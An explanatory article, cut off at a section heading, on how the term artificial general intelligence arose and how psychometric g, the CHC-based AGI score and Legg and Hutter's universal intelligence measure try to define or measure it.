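# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, and whether human intelligence is understood well enough to replicate

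## Where the term comes from and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with roughly the breadth of cognitive ability that people have. A person can learn to read a contract, plan a journey, play cards and calm an angry customer, and AGI would have a comparable range. A system that does only one kind of task, such as playing chess, is called narrow AI, however well it does that task. For as long as researchers have used the term AGI, they have disagreed about how good the machine must be, at which tasks, and whether to judge it by the skills it has or by its ability to learn them.

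The ambition is older than the name. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the words "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, according to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026). The proposal was about intelligence in general: it rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That turned out to be far harder than the founders expected, and most of the field moved to single problems such as medical diagnosis, theorem-proving and chess. By the late 1990s, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this frustration as the reason the new term caught on, in Scientific American's *In the Race to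 Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

### How the phrase arose

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997) used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He wrote that such systems might follow the design of the brain but did not have to, and that they did not have to be conscious.

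The people who made the phrase popular had not read Gubrud. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build broadly capable machines, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative, because narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel admits that he did not much love the name, but nobody sent him a better one. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

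Peter Voss, an AI developer who contributed a chapter to the book, published a version of that chapter online on 22 August 2002. Voss (2002), *Essentials of general intelligence*, supports the year because it already uses the abbreviation AGI throughout. It also gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the old and new titles seem to have overlapped for a while. The participants don't quite agree about who coined the term. Goertzel credits Legg, as does DeepMind's *The road to AGI*, whereas Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, say that Goertzel, Legg and Voss coined it together. Goertzel's account is probably the better one, since he disclaims credit for himself. He misremembers the book's date as 2005, though. The publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin (2006), *Artificial General Intelligence*, dates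 the hardcover to 30 November 2006.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to that term. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to programs like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "Narrow AI", the opposite of "general AI", was more polite, and Goertzel (2007) thinks he took that phrase from Kurzweil. The word "general" also appealed because it recalled g, the single statistical factor that psychologists use to summarise why people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Goertzel acknowledged that his own term was imperfect, since no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

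He also wanted a research community. One of his main goals, he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference began in Memphis in 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel found that many AI researchers had been hiding their AGI ambitions to protect their reputations. People outside the group could take the name as a slight. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that "AGI" was a pejorative because it divided the field into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on small goals. She added that several of those small goals, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

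The founders shared the phrase but meant different things by it. Gubrud was concerned with whether a machine could replace a human brain at work. Voss defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills that let a system acquire a wide range of specific ones, and he insisted that having a lot of knowledge and skills did not make a system generally intelligent. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel asked for a program that solves complex problems in many domains and also controls itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Legg has since offered a plainer standard, that a system exceed typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, quotes this standard in order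 to dispute it.

These definitions lead to different conclusions even in simple cases. Voss would consider a robot that learns about as flexibly as a dog a real step into general intelligence, since he counts a dog's learning as an intermediate degree of generality and his own project aimed first at roughly animal-level ability. But the robot could not run Gubrud's mine, and it would fail Legg's standard. If engineers instead gave a machine nearly every skill people now have, but no ability to learn another, it might barely meet Legg's standard of "virtually all", but Voss would reject it. The definitions also differ on feelings, which Pennachin and Goertzel include in their description, while Gubrud had said that not even consciousness was necessary.

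Some of the confusion comes from mixing up how well a system performs with how widely it can perform, a distinction Musser draws in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who reserve "AGI" for machines that are both general and highly capable will date its arrival much later than people who require only generality. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the foundations of AGI, treat the term's precise definition as part of what the field has to study, rather than something its members expected to fix in advance.

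### Language models and how people test them

In 2002 Voss planned to begin with perception and action and leave language and abstract thought until late in the project, whereas the systems that revived the argument about AGI in the 2020s began with language.

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. A neural network, for this purpose, is a very large mathematical formula containing adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network passages from an enormous collection of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word, or token). The training program then checks which word really came next and computes a penalty, usually

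$$\text{penalty} = -\ln p,$$

where *p* is the probability that the network had given to the correct word. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over a vast amount of text.

Training a network to predict the next word also pushes it to learn grammar and geography, because it predicts badly without them. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this makes next-word prediction unlike other narrow tasks, since there is no end to what one can ask of a machine that has mastered language. Voss and Jovanović drew the opposite conclusion from the same training method, objecting that almost all of such a model's knowledge is fixed in advance, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives.

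By 2026 developers usually train the model further after pretraining, using reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts earn a reward and so become more likely. Suppose the task is a mathematics problem whose answer a computer can check. The model produces many attempted solutions, the checker marks those that reach the right answer, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model produces more attempts like them. A solution can be rewarded even if no person has ever written it down. After this training the model still produces its output one token at a time, but its choice of token no longer reflects only what a human writer would probably have put next. The common description of language models as "just predicting the next word" is therefore incomplete. Many models also use tools, for example to search the web or run programs they have written.

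Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As with an exam, the score may not reflect the ability one cares about. Mitchell points out that a machine with a good mark on the bar exam may still be unable to do what a person with that mark can do. The score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the connecting software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Either figure can be defended as the fair one, though a person taking the test would expect to remember their earlier reasoning.

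### Matching and copying

"Replicating" human intelligence could mean matching what it achieves or copying how it works, and whether anyone can do it depends on the meaning chosen.

A pocket calculator, for example, matches and far exceeds human arithmetic while copying almost nothing of how people do it. To multiply 347 by 26 on paper, a person will typically work out 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, recalling the times tables and carrying digits, and then add the two to get 9,022. The calculator stores the numbers as electrical patterns of zeros and ones, and its circuits reach the same answer through a rapid series of elementary operations on those patterns. It doesn't make human mistakes such as misremembering 7 × 8 or forgetting to carry a digit. In related terms, its arithmetic is human-level (it performs as well as people do, by whatever internal means) but not human-like (it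 doesn't work or err in the way people do).

Conversely, a program can be human-like while falling well short of human level overall. Pennachin and Goertzel describe ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human psychology, as an excellent tool for modelling how people perform on fairly narrow and simple tasks, though many researchers have argued that it lacks the machinery for creative thought on a larger scale.

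Most people who set out to build AGI have aimed to match human intelligence rather than replicate it. Gubrud stated this aim in his definition, and Voss preferred designing a mind to reverse-engineering one. Pennachin and Goertzel thought a machine could be generally intelligent without passing Alan Turing's test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. They noted that people can't pass for pocket calculators either, because people are too slow.

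The calculator example may not carry over to general intelligence, because arithmetic has a complete specification. Engineers knew the right answer to every possible sum before they designed a circuit, so they could safely ignore the human method. No one has a specification like that for general intelligence. It may be possible to match it without copying it, as with arithmetic, or the human mind may be the only available guide to what the machine should do.

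Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation, or at least that computation can explain it. Turing held a version of this view, believing, as Nautilus puts it, that the human brain operated through computation, as a machine does. If he was right, a suitable computer could in principle think. But this doesn't establish which computation the brain performs, how anyone could find it, or what resources it would take to run. Matching human performance also doesn't strictly require computationalism to be true, since a machine might equal people's results by computation even if brains reach them in some other way.

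### Three separate questions

The term leaves three questions open: what counts as general intelligence, how well scientists understand human intelligence, and whether language models lead to AGI. People often argue as though answering one settled the others.

If everyone adopted Legg's standard, researchers would know what to test for, but they would know no more than before about how a brain meets it. Even if neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people would still have to decide whether a machine that learns like a dog, or one that does every office job but feels nothing, should be called AGI.

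Building a mind may not require understanding the human one, and may not lead to understanding it either. Developers don't write a language model's skills by hand. Training finds parameter settings that work, and the developers may not be able to say why they work, so gaps in neuroscience don't show that such a model must fail. A language model could also meet every definition of AGI without explaining human intelligence, because it might match human abilities without copying how people think. If language models stalled, that would count against only that method. Pennachin and Goertzel allowed for a similar possibility early on, when they wrote that AGI might eventually come from methods unrelated to any in their book.

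Only the question about language models really depends on the definition of AGI. Whether they lead to AGI can't be answered until the person asking says which definition they mean. On the loosest one, which requires breadth but no particular level of skill, Agüera y Arcas can say that language models reached AGI years ago.

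## General intelligence as psychologists measure it

Psychologists were measuring differences in general intelligence between people more than ninety years before Gubrud wrote about artificial general intelligence. Spearman (1904), in *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and that some common element must explain this. A modern set of tests might ask someone to define words, continue a series of numbers, picture a shape from another angle and repeat a list of digits backwards. Psychologists usually measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together by their correlation, which is 1 when the relation is perfect and 0 when there is none. Scores on all these tests correlate positively with one another, a finding psychologists call the positive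 manifold.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and this pattern has held up across tests, populations and cultures, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Some abilities could instead have come at the expense of others, since hours spent reading are hours not spent on puzzles. The single factor that summarises the pattern, g, also predicts school results, job performance and health. When researchers compute g from two independently designed sets of tests, the two versions correlate above 0.95.

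### How g comes out of the scores

Suppose a psychologist gives five tests to a large group of people. She first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 5. She then looks for the weighted sum of the five scores that spreads people out the most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and g is either this component or a close relative of it. (Factor analysis, the method psychologists more often use, first sets aside the part of each test's variance that no other test shares, so its numbers differ a little.)

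If every pair of tests correlates at the same value *r*, no test deserves more weight than another, so each gets a weight of 1/√5. The variance of the sum then has five terms of 1, one for each test, and twenty terms of *r*, one for each ordered pair of different tests:

$$\text{variance of the sum} = \tfrac{1}{5}(5 + 20r) = 1 + 4r, \qquad \text{share of the total} = \frac{1+4r}{5}.$$

With *r* = 0.4, the share is 2.6/5, or 52%, which is within the 40 to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical of people. The other four components account for 12% each. The baseline for comparison is 20%, which is the share each component would have if the five tests were completely unrelated.

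This arithmetic works only on differences between people. If everyone in the group became ten points better at everything, the correlations would stay the same, and so would g's share of the variance. A test that everyone passes has no variance, so it can't contribute. When AI researchers call a system general, they usually mean that it can do many things, but g's share doesn't measure how many things people can do. Krakauer starts from the point that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities and not simply the number of them.

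### A summary or a cause

Spearman thought that g was more than a statistic. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had trouble defining what it measured but believed that it tapped a kind of "mental energy". Later psychologists proposed processing speed, the efficiency of neurons or a particular network of brain regions instead. Krakauer separates these claims from the statistical finding. Psychological g is a single capacity in the mind that makes the scores correlate, while psychometric g is the first component of a table of scores. One can accept psychometric g without believing in psychological g, just as one can accept that a consumer price index summarizes thousands of prices well without believing that it causes them.

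If g is a mechanism, finding it would give engineers who hope to copy human intelligence a specific thing to build, but there may be no such thing to find if g is only an index. Krakauer names three theories in which test scores correlate without any single general ability, and a small model of each shows how this can happen.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 400, any two tests will share about 160, because 40% of the elements in one will also be in the other. If a score is the sum of the elements used, and people vary independently in each element, the correlation between two tests is 160/400, or 0.4. Five such tests yield a first factor with 52% of the variance, the same as in the example above, even though only about 10 of the 1,000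 elements are used in all five.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is a theory about development. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow: a child with a larger vocabulary can follow an explanation of fractions more easily, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean. In a simple version, each ability ends up at

$$x_i = K_i + m\sum_{j \neq i} x_j,$$

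where *K* is the level that the ability would have reached alone and *m* is the strength of the help. Take five abilities whose *K* values are completely independent and set *m* to 0.1, so that each ability gains a tenth of the level of each of the others. Solving the five equations gives abilities that correlate at about 0.32, and a first factor with about 46% of the variance. A child who happens to have one strong ability gets a little better at everything.

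Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway in 2016, attributes the correlations between test scores mainly to a handful of processes for controlling attention and keeping track of a task. In a hypothetical example, a shape-rotation test requires holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, a verbal test requires ignoring distractions and switching between rules, and a number test requires switching between rules and holding information in mind. Each pair of tests shares one process, so if the processes vary independently and contribute equally, every pair correlates at 0.5, even though all three tests share no single process. Kovacs and Conway also treat these processes as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of a puzzle halfway through will get it wrong no matter how good their spatial sense is.

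A table of correlations can't show which theory is right, since all of them can produce nearly the same table. Other evidence could help distinguish them. If mutualism is right, for example, correlations should grow as children develop, and training one ability should improve others, neither of which follows from Thomson's theory. But Spearman's finding alone doesn't show that people have a single faculty of general intelligence, however strong the correlations are, because Thomson's random sampling can produce correlations of any strength.

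### From one factor to a map of abilities

Some tests correlate more strongly with each other than their shared dependence on g would predict. Two vocabulary tests, for instance, have more in common with each other than either has with a puzzle about shapes. Psychologists use these leftover correlations to group tests into broad abilities less general than g. The most widely used result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines John Carroll's survey of decades of factor analyses with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's distinction between fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has already learned).

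CHC has three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed, but also smell and touch. One narrow ability is spatial scanning, which people use to find their way through a printed maze. The designers of nearly all major IQ tests now follow CHC, explicitly or implicitly, though some psychologists criticise it.

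*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this map into a scoring system for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its co-authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus, who has long been sceptical of claims that AGI is near. The scoring system covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, so 100% means AGI. It leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

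| Domain (10 points each) | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday facts, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, answering from a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, working out a hidden rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
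| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a request from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

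GPT-5 lost the most points in long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. Once training ended, the model could not learn anything lasting from its conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers work around this by putting everything relevant into the text the model reads for each request, but that this requires a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take weeks.

Most of the other losses involved pictures, sound or speed rather than text. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text but only 1 point of 4 for images and none for sound. It earned 3 points for its speed in reading, writing and calculating, and none on the other seven speed tests. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, suspect that even some of its lost reasoning points were due to errors in reading images. On Raven's matrices, a puzzle test with grids of shapes, the best models scored 15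 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions. (Adam Khoja is a co-author of the definition.) GPT-5 also lost 6 points in memory retrieval, 4 of them for hallucination, which means stating invented facts with confidence. On one test of obscure factual questions, it hallucinated more than 30% of the time.

### What the score means for a machine

The definition takes its domains from a theory that predates the argument about AI, so a company can't drop vision from the list after finding that its model performs badly on it. This is an advantage over an informal list of impressive feats, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, rates the definition highly for it. The paper adds that breadth here means covering all the domains, and that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows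 to new conditions.

The theory doesn't determine the weights. McGrew counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains and so give them 20% of the total. That choice is defensible, since later versions of CHC also separate them, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. A difference of a few points therefore doesn't mean much. Although the AGI score is based on CHC, it isn't a measure of g. It adds up the abilities in the middle of the hierarchy without taking into account how strongly they correlate.

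It is harder to tell whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine. When a person remembers a short story the next day, a psychologist can expect them to remember faces and routes reasonably well too, because those abilities go together in people. A language model might pass the same test by saving the story to a file, which shows little about whether it can learn a new skill from practice. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the general problem. If a system succeeds on legal questions with the relevant texts attached, its ability could be described equally well as "legal reasoning" or as "answering questions about supplied legal texts". The difference matters when a client's problem requires live research, but more questions of the same kind can't show which description is right.

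CHC also largely misses abilities that virtually everyone has to the same degree, because it comes from factor analyses of differences between people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly fill this gap with tasks that would be too easy for a human intelligence test, such as recalling what someone discussed yesterday. However, they chose those tasks using their own judgement rather than a century of psychometric research.

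Nobody seems to have published a score for a later model. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses their original figures. AI has improved a good deal since GPT-5, which stands at 150 on a composite index of benchmark results by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, stands at about 162, but that gap can't be converted into AGI points. GPT-6 Astra probably regains some of the lost reasoning points. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, and AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. A new score would be most informative for memory storage.

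The 57% figure is one model's score in 2025, not an estimate for December 2026. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article, he says newer models have made him more confident in that forecast.

### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

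Adding up domain scores can hide the complete absence of an ability. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth averages 90%, which sounds like near-AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a nearly identical case, in which the missing domain is long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. By contrast, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero.

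Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here the *s* values are the domain scores on a scale from 0 to 1. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the lowest scores dominate. Fourati's measure is the average of all these averages from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. It puts GPT-5 at 24% and GPT-4 at 7%. (He worked from slightly different figures, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.)

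The 24% is less precise than it looks. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, and the formula can't be calculated at all when *p* is negative. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the overall measure about 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a model's memory storage is a millionth of a person's or a hundredth, which no one can tell. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored between about 10% and 18%. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, so it's hard to see why they should agree.

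His underlying argument is better than his number. He says that human abilities depend on one another, and that a severe weakness in one limits what a person can do with the rest, much as in process overlap theory. But even in people, the dependence isn't total. Henry Molaison, a patient who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, kept a normal IQ. He was badly disabled, but it would be strange to say that he had no general intelligence, as a geometric mean with a true zero implies. GPT-5 also got full marks in mathematics with no memory storage.

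The ordinary average is a usable single measure of how much of the human range a system covers. But an average of any kind is a poor way to find out whether the system lacks something essential, which an employer needs to know before handing it a job that lasts for months.

### Looking for g in language models

Researchers have also applied Spearman's method to language models, treating the models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, with differing results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a positive manifold, with a single factor that accounted for about 66% of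 the variance.

That is more than g accounts for in people, but Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence. The benchmarks mostly drew on crystallised knowledge, and there was little evidence of fluid reasoning. They suggested the name "artificial general achievement". The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related distinction between skill and intelligence. Ilić and Gignac's sample predates models trained to reason at length before answering, so it can't show whether the description fits those.

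Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. If the five benchmarks were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.88, which is very high by the standards of human test scores.

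Steady progress could produce much of this correlation between benchmarks without any common ability. Later models are better at everything than early ones because developers build each model to improve on the last. Krakauer found that release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. If the benchmarks had only release date in common, their correlations would be between 0.47 and 0.72, and the first component would still account for between 58% and 78% of the variance. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the pattern.

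Size and training data may explain a good part of what remains. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and larger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of public benchmark results appears to be a proxy for model size, and that the factor is unnecessary once a statistical model includes size as a separate variable. Human populations have no equivalent, since people do not differ a hundredfold in their number of neurons.

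Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. If some pupils in a class had read one volume of an encyclopaedia and others had read twenty volumes of the same one, their marks in history, biology and law would correlate strongly, but the correlation would reflect how much they had read and would be little evidence of how well any of them could think. Many models are also derived from others in the same sample, and Reynolds warns that shared data or ancestry can make results look like independent evidence when they aren't.

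Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the first component's share, which on four benchmarks was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length or rely on tools. However, the 64% is based on four models, too few for his significance test to work. A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, shows a smaller fall, from 92% to 77% by September 2024. Even that fall could have another cause, since scores bunch together as the leading models approach full marks on a benchmark, and this alone can weaken correlations.

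Krakauer also argues that the models' abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor, because the correlations are mostly negative once he subtracts it. But the subtraction itself largely produces these negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. The average correlation between tests must then be roughly −1/4, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The pairs that remain positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are more informative because the subtraction pushes correlations down.

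Even if none of these objections held, a general factor would be poor evidence of AGI, because it can only cover abilities in which models differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample scored zero, that test would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis. The first component could then account for 90% of the differences among the models even though they all lacked an ability that nearly every person has.

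## Formal definitions: achieving goals and learning efficiently

IQ scores rank people against other people, and g summarises differences within a group, so neither can be used to score a machine on its own. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted an absolute scale that could cover people, dogs, chess programs and anything else that acts. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, identified common features, and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

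### A score over every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, the agent acts, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. A more intelligent player would also keep count of the results, and change the guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

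The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> halves with every extra bit. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of the weighted rewards over all the environments.

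There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, an IQ test might ask for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that make such choices to do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

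The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess, and chess is a fairly complicated environment, so it has a small weight. A crude program that records which action brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment. A program that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where humans would rank. The human brain is quite specialised for handling what human senses deliver, and they thought some learning programs might match it on this scale.

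### How the ranking depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only three environments, Coin, Lamp and Maze, and that their shortest descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits in one language and 3, 1 and 2 bits in another. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Agent A earns the full reward in Coin and nothing in the others. Agent B earns nothing in Coin and the full reward in Lamp and Maze.

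| | Original language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Coin | 1 bit: 0.5 | 3 bits: 0.125 |
| Weight of Lamp | 2 bits: 0.25 | 1 bit: 0.5 |
| Weight of Maze | 3 bits: 0.125 | 2 bits: 0.25 |
| **Score of agent A** | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **Score of agent B** | **0.375** | **0.75** |

Agent A is more intelligent in the original language and much less intelligent in the new one, though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

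Legg and Hutter knew that *K* depends on the language, but they relied on a standard theorem that limits how much. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of that program. They expected the program to be short for reasonable languages. But *K* is in the exponent, so a small change in length can change the weight a lot. Two extra bits cut Coin's weight to a quarter, and ten would cut it to about a thousandth.

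In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) took this criticism of Hutter's own measure to its extreme. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to one particular policy, such as doing nothing, but pays zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. If the language gives that environment a very short program and everything else a long one, hardly any other policy is worth trying. A similar method puts AIXI near the bottom by giving a very short program to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move and rewards every alternative. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

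Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their examples are unnatural, but ruling out such languages requires saying what a natural one would be, which is difficult. They discuss one failed attempt to find a neutral language mathematically, and point out that if we require short translations to and from a trusted language, we still have to choose the trusted language. Changing the agent doesn't help either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how extra exploration can make AIXI a better learner by reducing the harm from a bad set of weights, but anyone who wants to score AIXI still has to choose the weights.

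Even with an agreed language, nobody could calculate the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A short program that has produced nothing after a year might still produce the right description later. A search can therefore show that *K* is at most, say, 500 bits, but in general it can't show that no shorter program would work. Legg and Veness looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

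Legg and Hutter don't see this as a fault, because a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians also define randomness in a way they can't fully check, and use statistical tests to look for patterns. This is a fair defence of an uncomputable definition, but it doesn't answer the problem about language, because two people with unlimited computing power could still disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent.

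### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

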